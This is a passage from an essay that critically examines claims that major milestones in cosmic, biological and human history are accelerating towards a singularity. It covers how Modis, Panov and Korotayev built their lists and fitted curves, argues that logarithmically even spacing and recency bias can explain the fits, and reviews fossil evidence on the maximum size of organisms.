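The rule has some odd results. On the pooled list, multicellular life appears a billion years ago, 570 million years before the next milestone. The structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy share a milestone fifty years before 2000, and the next comes 45 years later. By the rule, that shared milestone added almost 13 million times as much complexity as multicellular life did. On Modis's own list, gunpowder comes 175 years before the Renaissance milestone, which includes the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method, and which comes 275 years before the Industrial Revolution. By the rule, gunpowder added more complexity than those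 three put together.

If the milestones are not equally important, shorter intervals need not mean faster change. On the pooled list, the interval after the Renaissance is 316 years, seven times the interval after the transistor. If the two events are equally important, the formula makes the transistor's contribution to complexity seven times larger. But if the Renaissance was seven times as important, the same dates give both events the same contribution, and complexity was growing no faster at the end than before. A list that includes lesser events from recent times will have shrinking intervals whether or not anything has sped up.

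Modis defends the assumption that milestones are equally important by keeping only the most important ones, which he expects to be similar in importance. He appeals to Pareto's rule, by which a fifth of the milestones would account for four fifths of the complexity. But the rule undermines his case, because in a Pareto distribution the same proportions hold again within the top fifth, so the leading items are the most unequal of all. Among 28 top milestones, five or six would together account for about four times as much complexity as all the others. Modis acknowledges that his error estimates leave out any error from treating milestones as equal.

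Modis also adjusts for differences between authors. If one author lists more milestones than another for the same period, Modis counts each milestone on the longer list as less important, and rescales the lists to give the same total complexity over the same span. This corrects for an author who includes milestones too readily in every period, but not for one who does so only for recent times.

### From 283 dates to 28

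To merge the lists, Modis plotted all the dates in a histogram, which counts how many dates fall into each span of time, or bin. After trying linear graphs with bins of several sizes, he chose bins that widen logarithmically going back in time, and set the widths so that each bin contained one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster gave the date of one of the 28 canonical milestones. The last milestone, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, has no interval yet because nobody knows when the next one will come.

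This choice of bins accounts for much of the evenness of the series. Each bin yields one milestone however many events it holds, and bins that widen by a roughly steady factor yield milestones roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The effect can be seen by counting the dates in Modis's appendix and comparing them with the canonical table, reprinted in his preprint *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024). A date on a boundary counts in the older row, and the table leaves out three entries that only mark the present.

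| Years ago | Lists with a date in this range | Dates in those lists | Canonical milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 10 | 69 | 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 10 | 62 | 3 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 9 | 24 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 12 | 50 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 6 | 17 | 3 |
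| 100 to 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Under 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From 10 billion to 100 years ago, every row of the canonical list has two to four milestones, but the original dates bunch heavily in some rows. This is partly because several authors list the same event, such as the origin of life. But the ten lists with dates between 1 billion and 10 billion years ago have about seven each in that row, while the five with dates between 100 and 1,000 years ago have only two each. On a logarithmic scale, the authors divided the distant past more finely than the pooled list does. For example, Sagan's fifteen daily entries cover a period with only four canonical milestones.

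As a result, each canonical milestone is 1.5 to 4 times as old as the next, except at the last step, from 50 years ago to 5. The bins account for much of this spacing, though how straight a line it produces is a separate question about curve fitting.

Merging also makes the dates of single events less accurate. The Cambrian explosion shares a cluster with the first trees, reptiles and amphibians, so it is dated to 430 million years ago, about 100 million years later than on Modis's own list. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is dated to 55 million years ago instead of 65 million. Modis explains that the dates are averages for whole clusters and can look somewhat off for single events. Averaging doesn't explain why his 2024 table lists "first use of tools" with the first dinosaurs, 210 million years ago. The same table puts agriculture at 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire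 at 11,000. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints a version with those two labels swapped.

### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

Kurzweil's pooled chart combines fifteen lists. The first twelve are Modis's outside lists. The thirteenth is Richard Coren's series of "critical transitions", which Modis had printed in an appendix after a reviewer pointed it out to him. The fourteenth is Modis's own list. The fifteenth, labelled "Modis 2003" in the chart's legend, is the canonical list, an average of thirteen of the others. An average adds no new evidence, and it tends to lie along the middle of whatever trend the other lists show. Kurzweil also plots the canonical milestones on a separate chart, and says that the clustering removes the noise from the lists.

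Modis objected to this in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of the book for the same journal. He concedes that he had not managed to find independent sources, although in 2002 he had written that the thirteen corroborated one another. Boyer's list came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and his own list consisted of his guesses. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both. Some sources were weak, including a biology professor's online class assignment that has since disappeared. Only Sagan's list came with dates and ran from the Big Bang to the present. Most of the others covered the part of history their authors specialised in, so the importance of an entry varied from list to list. Modis complains that Kurzweil neither checked the data nor estimated the uncertainties.

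The lists overlap in other ways too. Tobias's chapter comes from the published volume of the Los Angeles symposium, so two of the twelve outside lists come from the same book. Boyer's list has "first humans" at 2.6 million years ago and "widespread use of stone tools" at 1.7 million, and Sagan's has both entries with the same wording and dates. Kurzweil's book describes the fifteen lists as different, though Modis says he claimed they were independent. Their independence still matters, because Kurzweil offers them as proof that the line does not depend on his own selection. Modis had disclosed the main problems in 2002, so Kurzweil could have mentioned them.

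Modis overstates his case when he says that all the data for the graphs in Kurzweil's opening chapter came from his own articles, because Kurzweil's chart of some twenty events has separate sources. *Countdown to Singularity*, a page of references for that chart, cites research papers for many of the dates, including a study of carbon particles in ancient Greenland rocks for the date of early life. It doesn't explain why Kurzweil chose those events over others.

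The pooled data are weakest at the recent end. After Heidmann's entry for Copernicus and Galileo, 400 years ago, the thirteen lists contain only six more dates before the present. Four are from Modis's own list and two are from Boyer's, which Modis dated. The milestones at 50 years (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and at 5 years (the internet and the human genome) appear only in Modis's list. He says he included his list partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century. Sagan's list reaches the present, but its last entry combines modern science, global culture, nuclear weapons and space probes. When a canonical milestone had only one date, Modis could not calculate a spread between authors, so he gave it the average error of the other milestones.

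Coren's list offers a little outside support because it ends with digital computing. However, Coren counts the dates of computing and printing back from the year 2140, and no event follows computing on the list, so there is no interval to calculate from it to the next event. The shortest intervals on the chart, which make the present look exceptional, therefore come from one person's view of what mattered in the twentieth century.

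### A second list from Moscow

The best reply to these criticisms is a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov made without seeing Modis's. His series of twenty "biospheric revolutions", published in 2005, starts with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and ends with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev, who studies history on the largest scales, asked both men and found that neither had known about the other's work. He also compared their references and found that Modis used none of Panov's thirty sources, which were eighteen Russian works, nine Western works in Russian translation and three works in English.

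The events differ nearly as much. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Both have a milestone around 1950, but for Modis it is DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, while for Panov it is the point when most workers in industrial countries were in services or information. Both include the Cambrian explosion but date it quite differently. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev finds the match between them very weak. For instance, Panov has no milestone for flowering plants, and Modis has none for the standardised stone tools of 400,000 years ago.

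Panov clearly didn't copy Modis, so his list is better evidence than a fifteenth line on Kurzweil's chart, but the two could still have relied on the same conventions. Fifteen of Panov's twenty revolutions mark the start of a period that geologists, archaeologists or historians already use. These periods include the Paleozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, the Acheulean stone-tool culture, the Iron Age and the Middle Ages. Sagan's list also follows the geological periods. Textbooks in Moscow and New York share these divisions, and scholars divide the recent past into shorter periods partly because more evidence of it survives.

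Both lists also narrow in scope as they approach the present, from all life to mammals and apes, and then to a handful of human societies. Modis accepts that he takes a human point of view, and argues that it is the only one that counts. But that point of view affects the spacing of the milestones. A history leading to any other living species would also go into more detail about that species' closest relatives, which branched off most recently.

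Panov's series depends on uncertain dates too. He puts the build-up of oxygen in the air at 1.5 billion years ago, which makes the first interval 2.5 billion years and the second, up to the Cambrian, about 950 million. If the build-up is dated to 2.3 billion years ago, the middle of the range that Mills and colleagues give, the intervals become 1.7 and 1.75 billion years, and the series no longer shows an acceleration between them.

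### How people choose events

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a list of this kind and then gave reasons to distrust it. He counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years and finds a major development each time the distance halves. On his list, modern humans spread out of Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040. The bow and arrow follows at 256, agriculture at 128, writing at 64, and so on down to the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime. He allows an error of about 10 percent on each date.

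That allowance is generous, because a margin of 10 percent either side of each date covers 29 percent of the time on a logarithmic scale. If five candidate events fall at random within each halving, at least one will be within the margin about four times out of five. Many of Schmidhuber's entries are also long developments, such as the Renaissance or the Enlightenment, which are easier to match to a date than a single event. A later version, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2007), keeps the same dates but changes some of the events. Its entry for the year 2000 now opens with the dismantling of nuclear weapons after the Cold War.

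Schmidhuber warns readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the end of the series, which might lead him to notice the patterns he wants. He also points out that the people who compiled Kurzweil's lists are all contemporary, and imagines a historian in 1525 doing the same exercise. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in 1540.

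His explanation is that individuals and societies may both give equal amounts of memory to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space in the history books as the period from four to eight. If a textbook has room for one event per period, and the events lie 100, 200, 400 and 800 years back, the intervals between them shrink from 400 to 200 to 100 years. This acceleration comes entirely from how the book divides its space. An author who followed the same rule in 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500. Lists from earlier centuries would therefore be a good test, since a real acceleration towards our own time should look much weaker in them.

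Modis's data give the idea mixed support. His list, which he drew up without using bins, has two to four milestones in each tenfold stretch of time from 10 billion to 100 years ago, much as the memory rule predicts. But of the 23 dated milestones Boyer gave in answer to the same question, 13 fall between 1 and 10 billion years ago and none between 1 million and 5,000 years ago. Boyer's interests as a biochemist seem to have shaped his list more than any general rule of memory.

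Psychologists have tested the preference for recent events more directly. For *Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures* (2005), Liu, Goldstein-Hawes and colleagues asked people in six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events in world history and the most influential people of the last thousand years. More than two thirds of the events and people named were from the past hundred years. Pennebaker and colleagues (2006) also reported a preference for recent events.

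Liu, Paez and colleagues (2009), in *Representing World History in the 21st Century*, repeated the survey with 1,582 university students in twelve more countries between 2003 and 2006. Each student named the five people born in the last thousand years who had most affected world history, and seven events to teach in a seminar on the subject. On average, 72 percent of the events and 78 percent of the people came from the past hundred years. This preference for recent history was pervasive across the twelve countries, which included China and India, where the researchers thought a longer view of history might weaken it, and East Timor, where conflict had disrupted students' schooling.

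If the students had spread their choices evenly over the thousand years, about a tenth of the people would have come from the last hundred years. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the periods from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 years ago would each get a third of the people, so two thirds would come from the last hundred years. The actual figure was 78 percent, which is closer to his rule's prediction than to an even spread. The comparison is rough, because the rule's prediction changes with the length of the most recent period.

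Other studies give mixed evidence of a recency bias. *Social representations of history, wars and politics*, a study of 1,179 students in seven countries in Latin America, Europe and Africa, found the bias when students rated the importance of events and leaders. According to *Who remembers the Beatles?*, studies of how many political leaders people can recall in the United States and China suggest that recall falls off in a straight line across recent leaders, whereas Schmidhuber's rule implies a steep drop that then flattens out. *Remembering the Leaders of China* reports no recency effect for most periods of Chinese history and could not fully explain why.

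Surveys like these can't show whether the students named so many recent events because their memory was biased or because more people were alive in recent times and more happened. Some of their choices do seem to reflect when they were surveyed. George W. Bush, who was president at the time, was among the most important figures of the millennium for students in at least six of the twelve countries in the later survey. The students also mostly named wars and politicians, whereas Modis's sources were largely scientists writing about fossils and stars, who may choose events differently. So far, the evidence about memory comes from people who were not listing milestones in evolution.

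## Curves fitted to the lists, and what even spacing would produce anyway

Modis's 28 canonical milestones lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and so do the events on Panov's list. Modis, Panov and Korotayev all fitted formulas to these dates. The formulas nearly agree about the past but differ about the coming decades, when the rate of change falls in one and becomes infinite in the others. The fits also can't show whether the line comes from history or from the choice of events, because an author who spaces events evenly on a logarithmic scale will produce the same curve whatever happened.

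### Modis's S-curve

Modis fitted two curves to the complexity that each canonical milestone adds, which by his definition is the milestone rate times a constant. One was an exponential, in which each interval is shorter than the last by a fixed factor forever. The other was the growth rate of a logistic, which starts in almost the same way, reaches a peak and then declines. He put each milestone's number on the horizontal axis instead of its date, because the dates are so close together near the present that neither curve could describe them in calendar time. The step from milestone 5 to milestone 6 is therefore as wide as the step from 27 to 28, although the first took 570 million years and the second took 45 years.

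He compared the curves using chi-square, a statistic calculated by dividing each point's distance from the curve by that point's estimated error, squaring the results and adding them up. A good fit gives a total close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of points minus the number of adjustable constants.

| Curve | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | Confidence level | Next three intervals |
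|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 28.3 | 25 | 30% | 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years |
| Logistic | 20.2 | 24 | 70% | 38, 45 and 69 years |

The logistic's 70 percent confidence level means that if it were the true curve and the error estimates were correct, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large 70 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the logistic has a 70 percent chance of being right. The exponential's confidence level is 30 percent, which is no reason to reject it.

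A fall of eight in chi-square for one extra constant would normally be good evidence for the logistic, but the size of the fall depends on the error estimates. Modis warns that these estimates don't fully reflect disagreements over dates. They are also weakest for the most recent milestones, which matter a great deal here and have only one date each.

The visible sign of a slowdown is the last interval. The intervals after the Renaissance are 314, 125, 50 and 45 years, so the last is only slightly shorter than the one before it. Modis's fitted exponential implies a last interval of about 29 years, and his logistic about 42. But the shrinking had paused before. Successive intervals barely shrank in two earlier cases, from 12.0 to 11.4 million years and from 997 to 901 years, and in another they grew from 71 to 84 million years. Each time, they later resumed shrinking. Another pause, between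 dates from Modis's own list, is therefore weak evidence of a permanent change.

Modis nevertheless inferred from the logistic that the universe is about halfway through its life, because the curve is symmetrical and peaks around 1990. He was more cautious in 2006, writing that there were too many uncertainties "to take these fits seriously".

Modis (2025) repeated the exercise in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, starting with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago and ending with AI, which he dates to 2023. He pooled 128 dates into 14 milestones, using Sagan, Boyer, a list he made with a colleague, and 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT, with a few additions from scientists who had seen his list. The logistic again peaks at about the present, and the next milestone is predicted for between 2050 and 2052. Modis explains that everything before the Renaissance follows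 an exponential and barely affects the result. Whether the curve bends therefore depends on the last six milestones.

### The hyperbola

Modis's curve is exponential in milestone number but hyperbolic in calendar time, for the same reason as the toy series whose intervals halved. Its intervals shrink by a factor of 2.13 each time, so all future milestones fit into less than 26 years. Modis observed that, if the exponential held, people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that could ever happen. He considered this a common-sense argument for the logistic.

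Korotayev fitted the hyperbola directly. He left out the Big Bang, as Kurzweil had, and plotted the milestone rate against the time remaining until a singularity date t*. He then used least squares to find the date that gave the best fit. For the canonical milestones the result was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the year and the rate is in milestones per year. For Panov's list he found 1.886/(2027 − t). He had allowed the time remaining to carry an exponent, and the best values were 1.003 and 1.01, so he rounded both to 1. R², the share of the variation in the rates that a curve accounts for, was 0.9989 for the canonical milestones and 0.9991 for Panov's.

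Under the formula, milestones two thousand years before the singularity date come about a thousand years apart, and those two billion years before it come about a billion years apart.

Korotayev also objects to Kurzweil's word "exponential", because even the best exponential curve in calendar time fits the dates poorly. The correction is sound regardless of where the milestones came from.

Korotayev interprets the date, around 2029, as a turning point after which evolution on Earth will gradually slow down, whereas Kurzweil expects change to become enormously faster around then. Korotayev thinks the slowdown began some decades ago. He therefore expects much the same future as Modis, even though Korotayev fitted a curve that becomes infinite and Modis fitted one that levels off.

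Panov had already fitted his own list differently in *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005). He assumed that the time left before a limit date shrinks by a constant factor from each revolution to the next. The best fit gave a factor of 2.67 ± 0.15 and a limit date of 2004 ± 15. He acknowledges that there is no exact method for choosing the revolutions, and says that any of his dates could move by up to 30 percent of its distance from the present. He calls the formula a description of the data, not a theory of evolution.

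| Fit | List | Pattern | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, exponential | Canonical milestones | Each interval 2.13 times shorter than the last | Limit by 2026 |
| Modis, logistic | Canonical milestones | Similar until recently, then longer intervals | Peak about 1990 |
| Panov | His own | Each event 2.67 times closer to the limit | Limit 2004 ± 15 |
| Korotayev | Canonical milestones | 2.054/(2029 − t) | Limit 2029 |
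| Korotayev | Panov's | 1.886/(2027 − t) | Limit 2027 |

### What even spacing produces

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) applies an idea much like Schmidhuber's memory rule to all of Modis's list. If an author spreads events evenly along a timeline marked 10, 100, 1,000 years ago and so on, the spacing alone produces the acceleration.

Suppose each milestone is r times closer to the present than the one before. A milestone that happened T years ago is followed by one that happened T/r years ago, so the interval between them is

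T − T/r = T(1 − 1/r).

In terms of the milestone rate, this means

rate = C/T, with C = r/(r − 1).

This is Korotayev's formula with the present as the singularity date. If r = 2, then C = 2, close to his value of 2.054. The slope on a log-log plot is exactly −1 for any value of r, so an exponent near 1 shows only that r stays roughly constant.

The older canonical milestones follow the rule closely at first:

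| Milestone, years ago | Next milestone, years ago | r | Actual interval | T/2 | Interval from Korotayev's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 billion | 2.00 | 2 billion | 2 billion | 1.95 billion |
| 2 billion | 1 billion | 2.00 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.97 billion |
| 1 billion | 430 million | 2.33 | 570 million | 500 million | 487 million |
| 430 million | 210 million | 2.05 | 220 million | 215 million | 209 million |
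| 210 million | 139 million | 1.51 | 71 million | 105 million | 102 million |

Halving the age of each milestone predicts the next interval about as well as the fitted formula does, and both methods fail in the last row.

The constant C also depends on which point in each interval the rate is assigned to. Korotayev uses the start, which gives 1.6 for Panov's ratio r of 2.67. Using the midpoint would make C equal to (r + 1)/(2(r − 1)), or 1.1, which is why Korotayev's colleague Alexey Fomin got a value closer to 1 than to 2. The choice matters if anyone treats the formula as a continuous rate. Integrating 2.054/(2029 − t) from the origin of the Milky Way to 1995 gives 40 milestones, but the list has only 26 after that origin.

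Both a real hyperbolic acceleration and a list-maker with a logarithmic sense of what deserves mention would produce milestones evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the derivation doesn't prove that the acceleration is an illusion. The post's author suspected that population growth was still the main driver of the historical part of the series, and left open how much each explanation contributes.

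Modis made a similar point in a 2012 book chapter, which he quotes in his 2025 paper. He wrote that society remembers fewer events the further back it looks, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He says he got the passage printed despite the editor's vehement objections.

He answers that events of the highest importance are likely to be remembered even over 700,000 years. He adds that the fit depends mainly on the period since the Renaissance, which is too short for us to have forgotten a great milestone. But grouping older events together is enough to produce the bias, even if nobody forgets them. The canonical list counts the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method as one milestone, although they were spread over more than a century. It counts the transistor and the internet separately. The 2006 post similarly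 argues that a list-maker today would reduce the sixteenth century to the Reformation but find half a dozen great events in the twentieth.

A mechanism for the hyperbola would strengthen the case that it is real. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) accept both of Korotayev's fits and suggest that new things arise from combinations of existing ones. If M milestones have already happened, there are 2^M − 1 groups of one or more of them. The model gives a group of i milestones a weight of αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1, so larger combinations succeed less often. Adding up the weights of all the groups gives a rate proportional to (1 + α)^M for large M. Each milestone therefore multiplies the rate by the same factor, which produces a hyperbola when the rate is plotted against calendar time. The best-fitting values of α are 0.67 for the canonical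 milestones and 0.84 for Panov's list.

This model has a singularity only when M is treated as continuous. Real milestones come one at a time, and the step-by-step version of the model stays finite at every date. Bellina and colleagues therefore warn against using the fitted values for long-term predictions.

The model shows that a hyperbola could have a natural cause, but the good fit to the dates doesn't support that cause over list-making. A rate that rises by a constant factor at every milestone is another description of even logarithmic spacing. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind these milestones, and it is hard to imagine one that covers them all. Engineers combine existing parts, but it isn't clear how the first flowering plants and an asteroid impact could combine to produce a later milestone.

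### Why an R² of 0.999 says little

R² compares a curve's errors with the total variation in the data. On the canonical list, the longest interval is about 130 million times the shortest, so a curve that gets each interval roughly right will account for nearly all of the variation. Calculated from Modis's dates, R² would still be about 0.985 if every interval on the list were wrong by a factor of two, with half too long and half too short in no particular order.

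Korotayev's formula fits the list with an R² of 0.9989, yet it misses some intervals by more than a third, which would be a large error for a physical law. For the interval after the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, it gives 1.07 million years, while the list has 1.65 million. For the interval after the first mammals and dinosaurs, it gives 102 million years instead of 71 million.

Log-log charts also make such errors hard to see. If an axis covers ten powers of ten, doubling a number moves its point by only 3 percent of the axis. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blog post about Kurzweil's chart, calls this kind of graph extraordinarily forgiving. It also cites the blogger Kevin Drum, who extended Kurzweil's line and calculated that by March 2006 a major innovation should have been arriving about once a week. Kurzweil replied that he meant to show a general trend in the past, not to provide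 a model for extrapolation. That defence is reasonable, but it means giving up any claim that the line is precise.

The two axes are not independent, because both come from the same dates. The interval to the next milestone can't be longer than the time remaining until the singularity date, since that milestone also has to come before that date. If a list has at least a couple of milestones in every tenfold stretch of time, the interval can't be much shorter than the time remaining either. These limits confine the points to a narrow band around the line before anyone fits a curve.

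*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) provides an extreme example of this effect. It applies the same method to the early universe, from the first instants after the Big Bang to the formation of stars and galaxies. There the milestones get further apart, and the rate is 0.549 divided by the time since the Big Bang, with an R² of 0.999996. Korotayev remarks that this "seems too good". Each cosmic phase ends so much later than the one before that its length is almost equal to its end date. The method calculates the rate as one divided by the length, which gives a hyperbola for any dates spaced this widely. The constant has to be close to one half because the method uses the midpoint of each phase, which lies at about half the end date.

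The paper makes this criticism only of the cosmic series. It applies less strongly to the milestones of life and culture, which typically get closer by a factor of two or three instead of thousands or millions. But those milestones also obey the identity interval = T(1 − 1/r), and 1 − 1/r changes only from 0.50 to 0.67 as r goes from 2 to 3. As a better test, the paper suggests plotting the logarithm of each event's distance from the singularity against its number in the sequence. R² for the cosmic events then drops to 0.97. Panov had plotted his revolutions this way in 2005, and his points lie near a straight line. His spacing is therefore fairly even, though the plot can't show whether that reflects the history itself or his choice of events.

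The fit looks much worse on linear axes. The 2006 post on the Special Present fallacy plotted Modis's intervals against their distance from the present and found an R² of 0.7. That figure isn't a fair measure of the whole series either, because the few oldest milestones dominate a linear plot.

Modis had criticized R² in his 2006 review of Kurzweil's book. He drew points on a steep line and compared them with an almost horizontal line. The correlation was perfect even though the second line was far from most of the points, because a correlation measures only whether two things rise together. He recommended chi-square or a simple sum of squared differences instead. His own 2025 paper reports an R² of 0.985, but it also gives the slope and intercept of the fitted values against the data, which would reveal such a mismatch.

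A curve can also have a high R² when the data include long periods without any acceleration. The *Britannica* list, one of the thirteen that Modis pooled, has nine entries from plants colonising the land 420 million years ago to the mass extinction 66 million years ago. The gaps between them are 50, 10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74 million years, with no tendency to shrink. Modis noticed that important events came at a roughly constant rate from about 800 million to 20 million years ago. He divided the whole history into seven S-shaped steps, with milestones crowded together in some periods and regularly spaced in others. He drew the steps by eye because each had too few points for a proper fit.

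### Two lists and nearly the same curve

Korotayev's strongest argument is that the two independent lists follow almost identical hyperbolas, although neither man had tried to fit that formula. He writes that he had serious doubts about both men's work and many complaints about their choice of events and dates, but this agreement changed his mind. If the curve were an accident of one author's taste, a second author should have got a different one.

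The argument is not compelling, because even spacing largely determines all three numbers in the formula.

- The exponent is 1 whenever the spacing is even, and it doesn't matter whether each milestone is twice or three times as close as the one before.
- The constant C changes little with the length of the list. A list with two milestones in every tenfold stretch of time has C = 1.5, and a list with four has C = 2.3. Panov's ratio of 2.67 gives 1.6. Korotayev's figure of 1.886 goes with an exponent of 1.01, and if the exponent is exactly 1, Panov's dates give about 1.7.
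- The singularity date depends mostly on the last few entries. Moving it by 25 years makes no visible difference to an event four billion years ago, but it matters a great deal for an event in 1950.

The last two milestones fall in 1950 and 1995 on Modis's list, and in 1950 and 1991 on Panov's. In an evenly spaced series, where each interval is r times as long as the next, the time left after the last milestone is the last interval divided by r − 1. With a last interval of 41 to 45 years and a ratio between 2 and 3, the limit has to fall roughly between 2010 and 2040. Any two evenly spaced lists that were written around 2000 and ended this way would therefore give singularity dates within about thirty years of each other.

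The actual gap of two years is smaller than that, but it shouldn't impress us much. Panov's method gave 2004 for a list on which Korotayev's method gives 2027, so the choice of method affects the date more than the difference between the lists does. Korotayev warns against taking the matching dates too seriously. He is also struck by how close they are to the date in von Foerster's 1960 formula for world population, though Bellina and colleagues object that the population formula describes a number of people, while the milestone formula describes a rate.

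The even spacing of both lists is all that remains of the argument. It needs explaining, since a list-maker doesn't have to produce even spacing, as Boyer's list shows. Modis's widening bins explain much of it for the canonical list.

Panov took the human-history events on his list from the periods used by the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. According to Panov's own paper, Diakonov had already argued that history was accelerating toward a singularity, and Kapitza had proposed that human evolution speeds up by a factor of 2.5 to 3 from one stage to the next. Panov cites both as earlier findings that his result confirms. Although his list is independent of Modis, its human half comes from people who had already concluded that periods shrink by about the factor he found, so his ratio of 2.67 confirms very little.

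### What could tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is still to examine lists written in earlier centuries, and the fitted formula makes that test more exact. If the acceleration is real and leads to a singularity at a fixed date in the twenty-first century, Korotayev's formula implies that an author in 1600 should have found recent major milestones about 200 years apart, and an author in 1900 about 60 years apart. If the acceleration comes from the author's viewpoint, both lists should have shown intervals shrinking to a few decades or less, with a singularity close to the year of writing.

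*A Cute Gimmick* gives an improvised list of this kind for 1906. It puts the printing press 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. On average, each event is 2.06 times closer to 1906 than the one before, almost the same ratio as in Modis's exponential fit. The post's joking conclusion is that humans were due to transcend biology around 1945. A hyperbola fitted to the six dates puts the singularity even earlier, in about 1914. The telegraph and the telephone are 40 years apart on this list, whereas Korotayev's formula implies a gap of 94 years.

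The example shows how easily a list can converge on the wrong century, but it is a weak test for the same reason as Schmidhuber's imagined historian of 1525, because a writer in 2006 chose the events to make the point. A proper test would use lists that people drew up at the time for other purposes, and the method for comparing events on lists of different lengths would be fixed in advance.

Korotayev reports that in 1909 Henry Adams calculated when human history would reach a singularity, and got 1921 from one version of the calculation and 2025 from another. The 1921 date is only twelve years after he was writing, as we would expect if the viewpoint explanation were right, while the 2025 date is close to the modern fits, as we would expect from a real law. Because the result depended so heavily on the version, we can't use Adams's work to choose between the two explanations.

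Another test is to look at histories that do not end with us. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) describes fits to the major evolutionary events of seven lineages, including horses, primates, rodents and two groups of dinosaurs. Each lineage gets its own critical date and ratio between successive intervals. Evolution slowed down in sea urchins and their relatives, and in the early stages of the rodent lineage. If events in a dinosaur lineage crowded toward a date long before the present, an author's closeness to the present couldn't explain it. But two adjustable numbers per lineage make a good fit easier to get, and the lineages that slowed down count against a single law of acceleration for all life.

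Panov made one prediction outside the period used to fit his curve, by extending the series one step back to the origin of life. The curve implied that the chemical evolution leading to the first cells should have taken five to seven billion years. On Earth it apparently took less than 0.2 billion, which is shorter by a factor of at least 25. The mismatch appears on his graph as a sharp kink that he compares to a hockey stick. Panov proposed that the chemical evolution took place on planets around older stars and that life then spread to Earth through space, rather than concluding that the law fails before the first cells. He calls this a hypothesis and suggests testing it by checking whether life elsewhere in the galaxy, if any is found, has the same chemical basis as ours.

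## Measured rates in fossils and stone tools

Researchers can choose one trait and measure it in every period that left specimens. They then don't have to argue over which events belong on a list, or whether the first mammals count for as much as the printing press, though the result still depends on the trait they choose. If smooth acceleration holds for a trait, its growth should be slowest in the oldest material and speed up toward the present.

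### The largest organism of each period

For *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years* (2009), Payne, Boyer and colleagues looked up the largest known fossil from each division of geological time and calculated its volume from its dimensions. They had only 93 measurements, but each one sets an upper limit on the size of many other fossils. If an ammonite is the largest ever found, the thousands or millions of others that people have seen must all be smaller.

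Over 3.5 billion years, the maximum volume of organisms grew by about 16 powers of ten. Three quarters of that growth came in two bursts that together lasted about a fifth of the history of life. In the earlier burst, about 1.9 billion years ago, the largest organisms went from microscopic cells to *Grypania*, a fossil visible to the naked eye and probably a eukaryote. The maximum then stayed roughly constant for about a billion years. Between 600 and 450 million years ago, it rose by almost six more powers of ten, as Ediacarans, then Cambrian arthropods, and then Ordovician shelled relatives of squid became the largest organisms yet.

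Maximum size has grown much more slowly since the later burst, whereas smooth acceleration predicts faster growth. The blue whale is only about one and a half powers of ten larger than the largest Ordovician animal, and the giant sequoia is about three powers larger. During the burst, the maximum grew by about four powers of ten per 100 million years. Since then, even counting the sequoia, it has grown by about 0.7 powers of ten per 100 million years, a sixth of the earlier rate.

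Before this study, only the biologist John Tyler Bonner had tried to chart size over the whole history of life, and his figure showed a gradual, unbroken rise. Payne and colleagues point out that Bonner did not tie his data to particular fossils and plotted them on a nonlinear time axis. The steps appeared when they plotted actual specimens on a linear time axis.

The steps also rule out a simple random process. If lineages were equally likely to get bigger or smaller, the largest size would tend to grow with the square root of time, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. It would not stay level for a billion years and then rise rapidly.

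The date of the earlier burst is less certain. Some researchers think the oldest *Grypania* specimens are tangles of microbial filaments. If they are right, the jump came about 1.6 billion years ago but was about as large. It may also look more sudden than it was, because few fossils of that age survive.

Payne and colleagues link the bursts to the eukaryotic cell and to multicellular bodies, but neither innovation was enough alone. The oldest definite multicellular eukaryote, a red alga, lived about 1.2 billion years ago, about 600 million years before the sharp increase in size. They suggest that large bodies required more oxygen, since both bursts came during or shortly after rises in atmospheric oxygen. An experiment described in *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* complicates that explanation. Over about 800 generations, simple multicellular organisms readily evolved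 larger size when they had plenty of oxygen or could not use it at all, but intermediate levels limited this growth. A small rise in oxygen might therefore have delayed large bodies.

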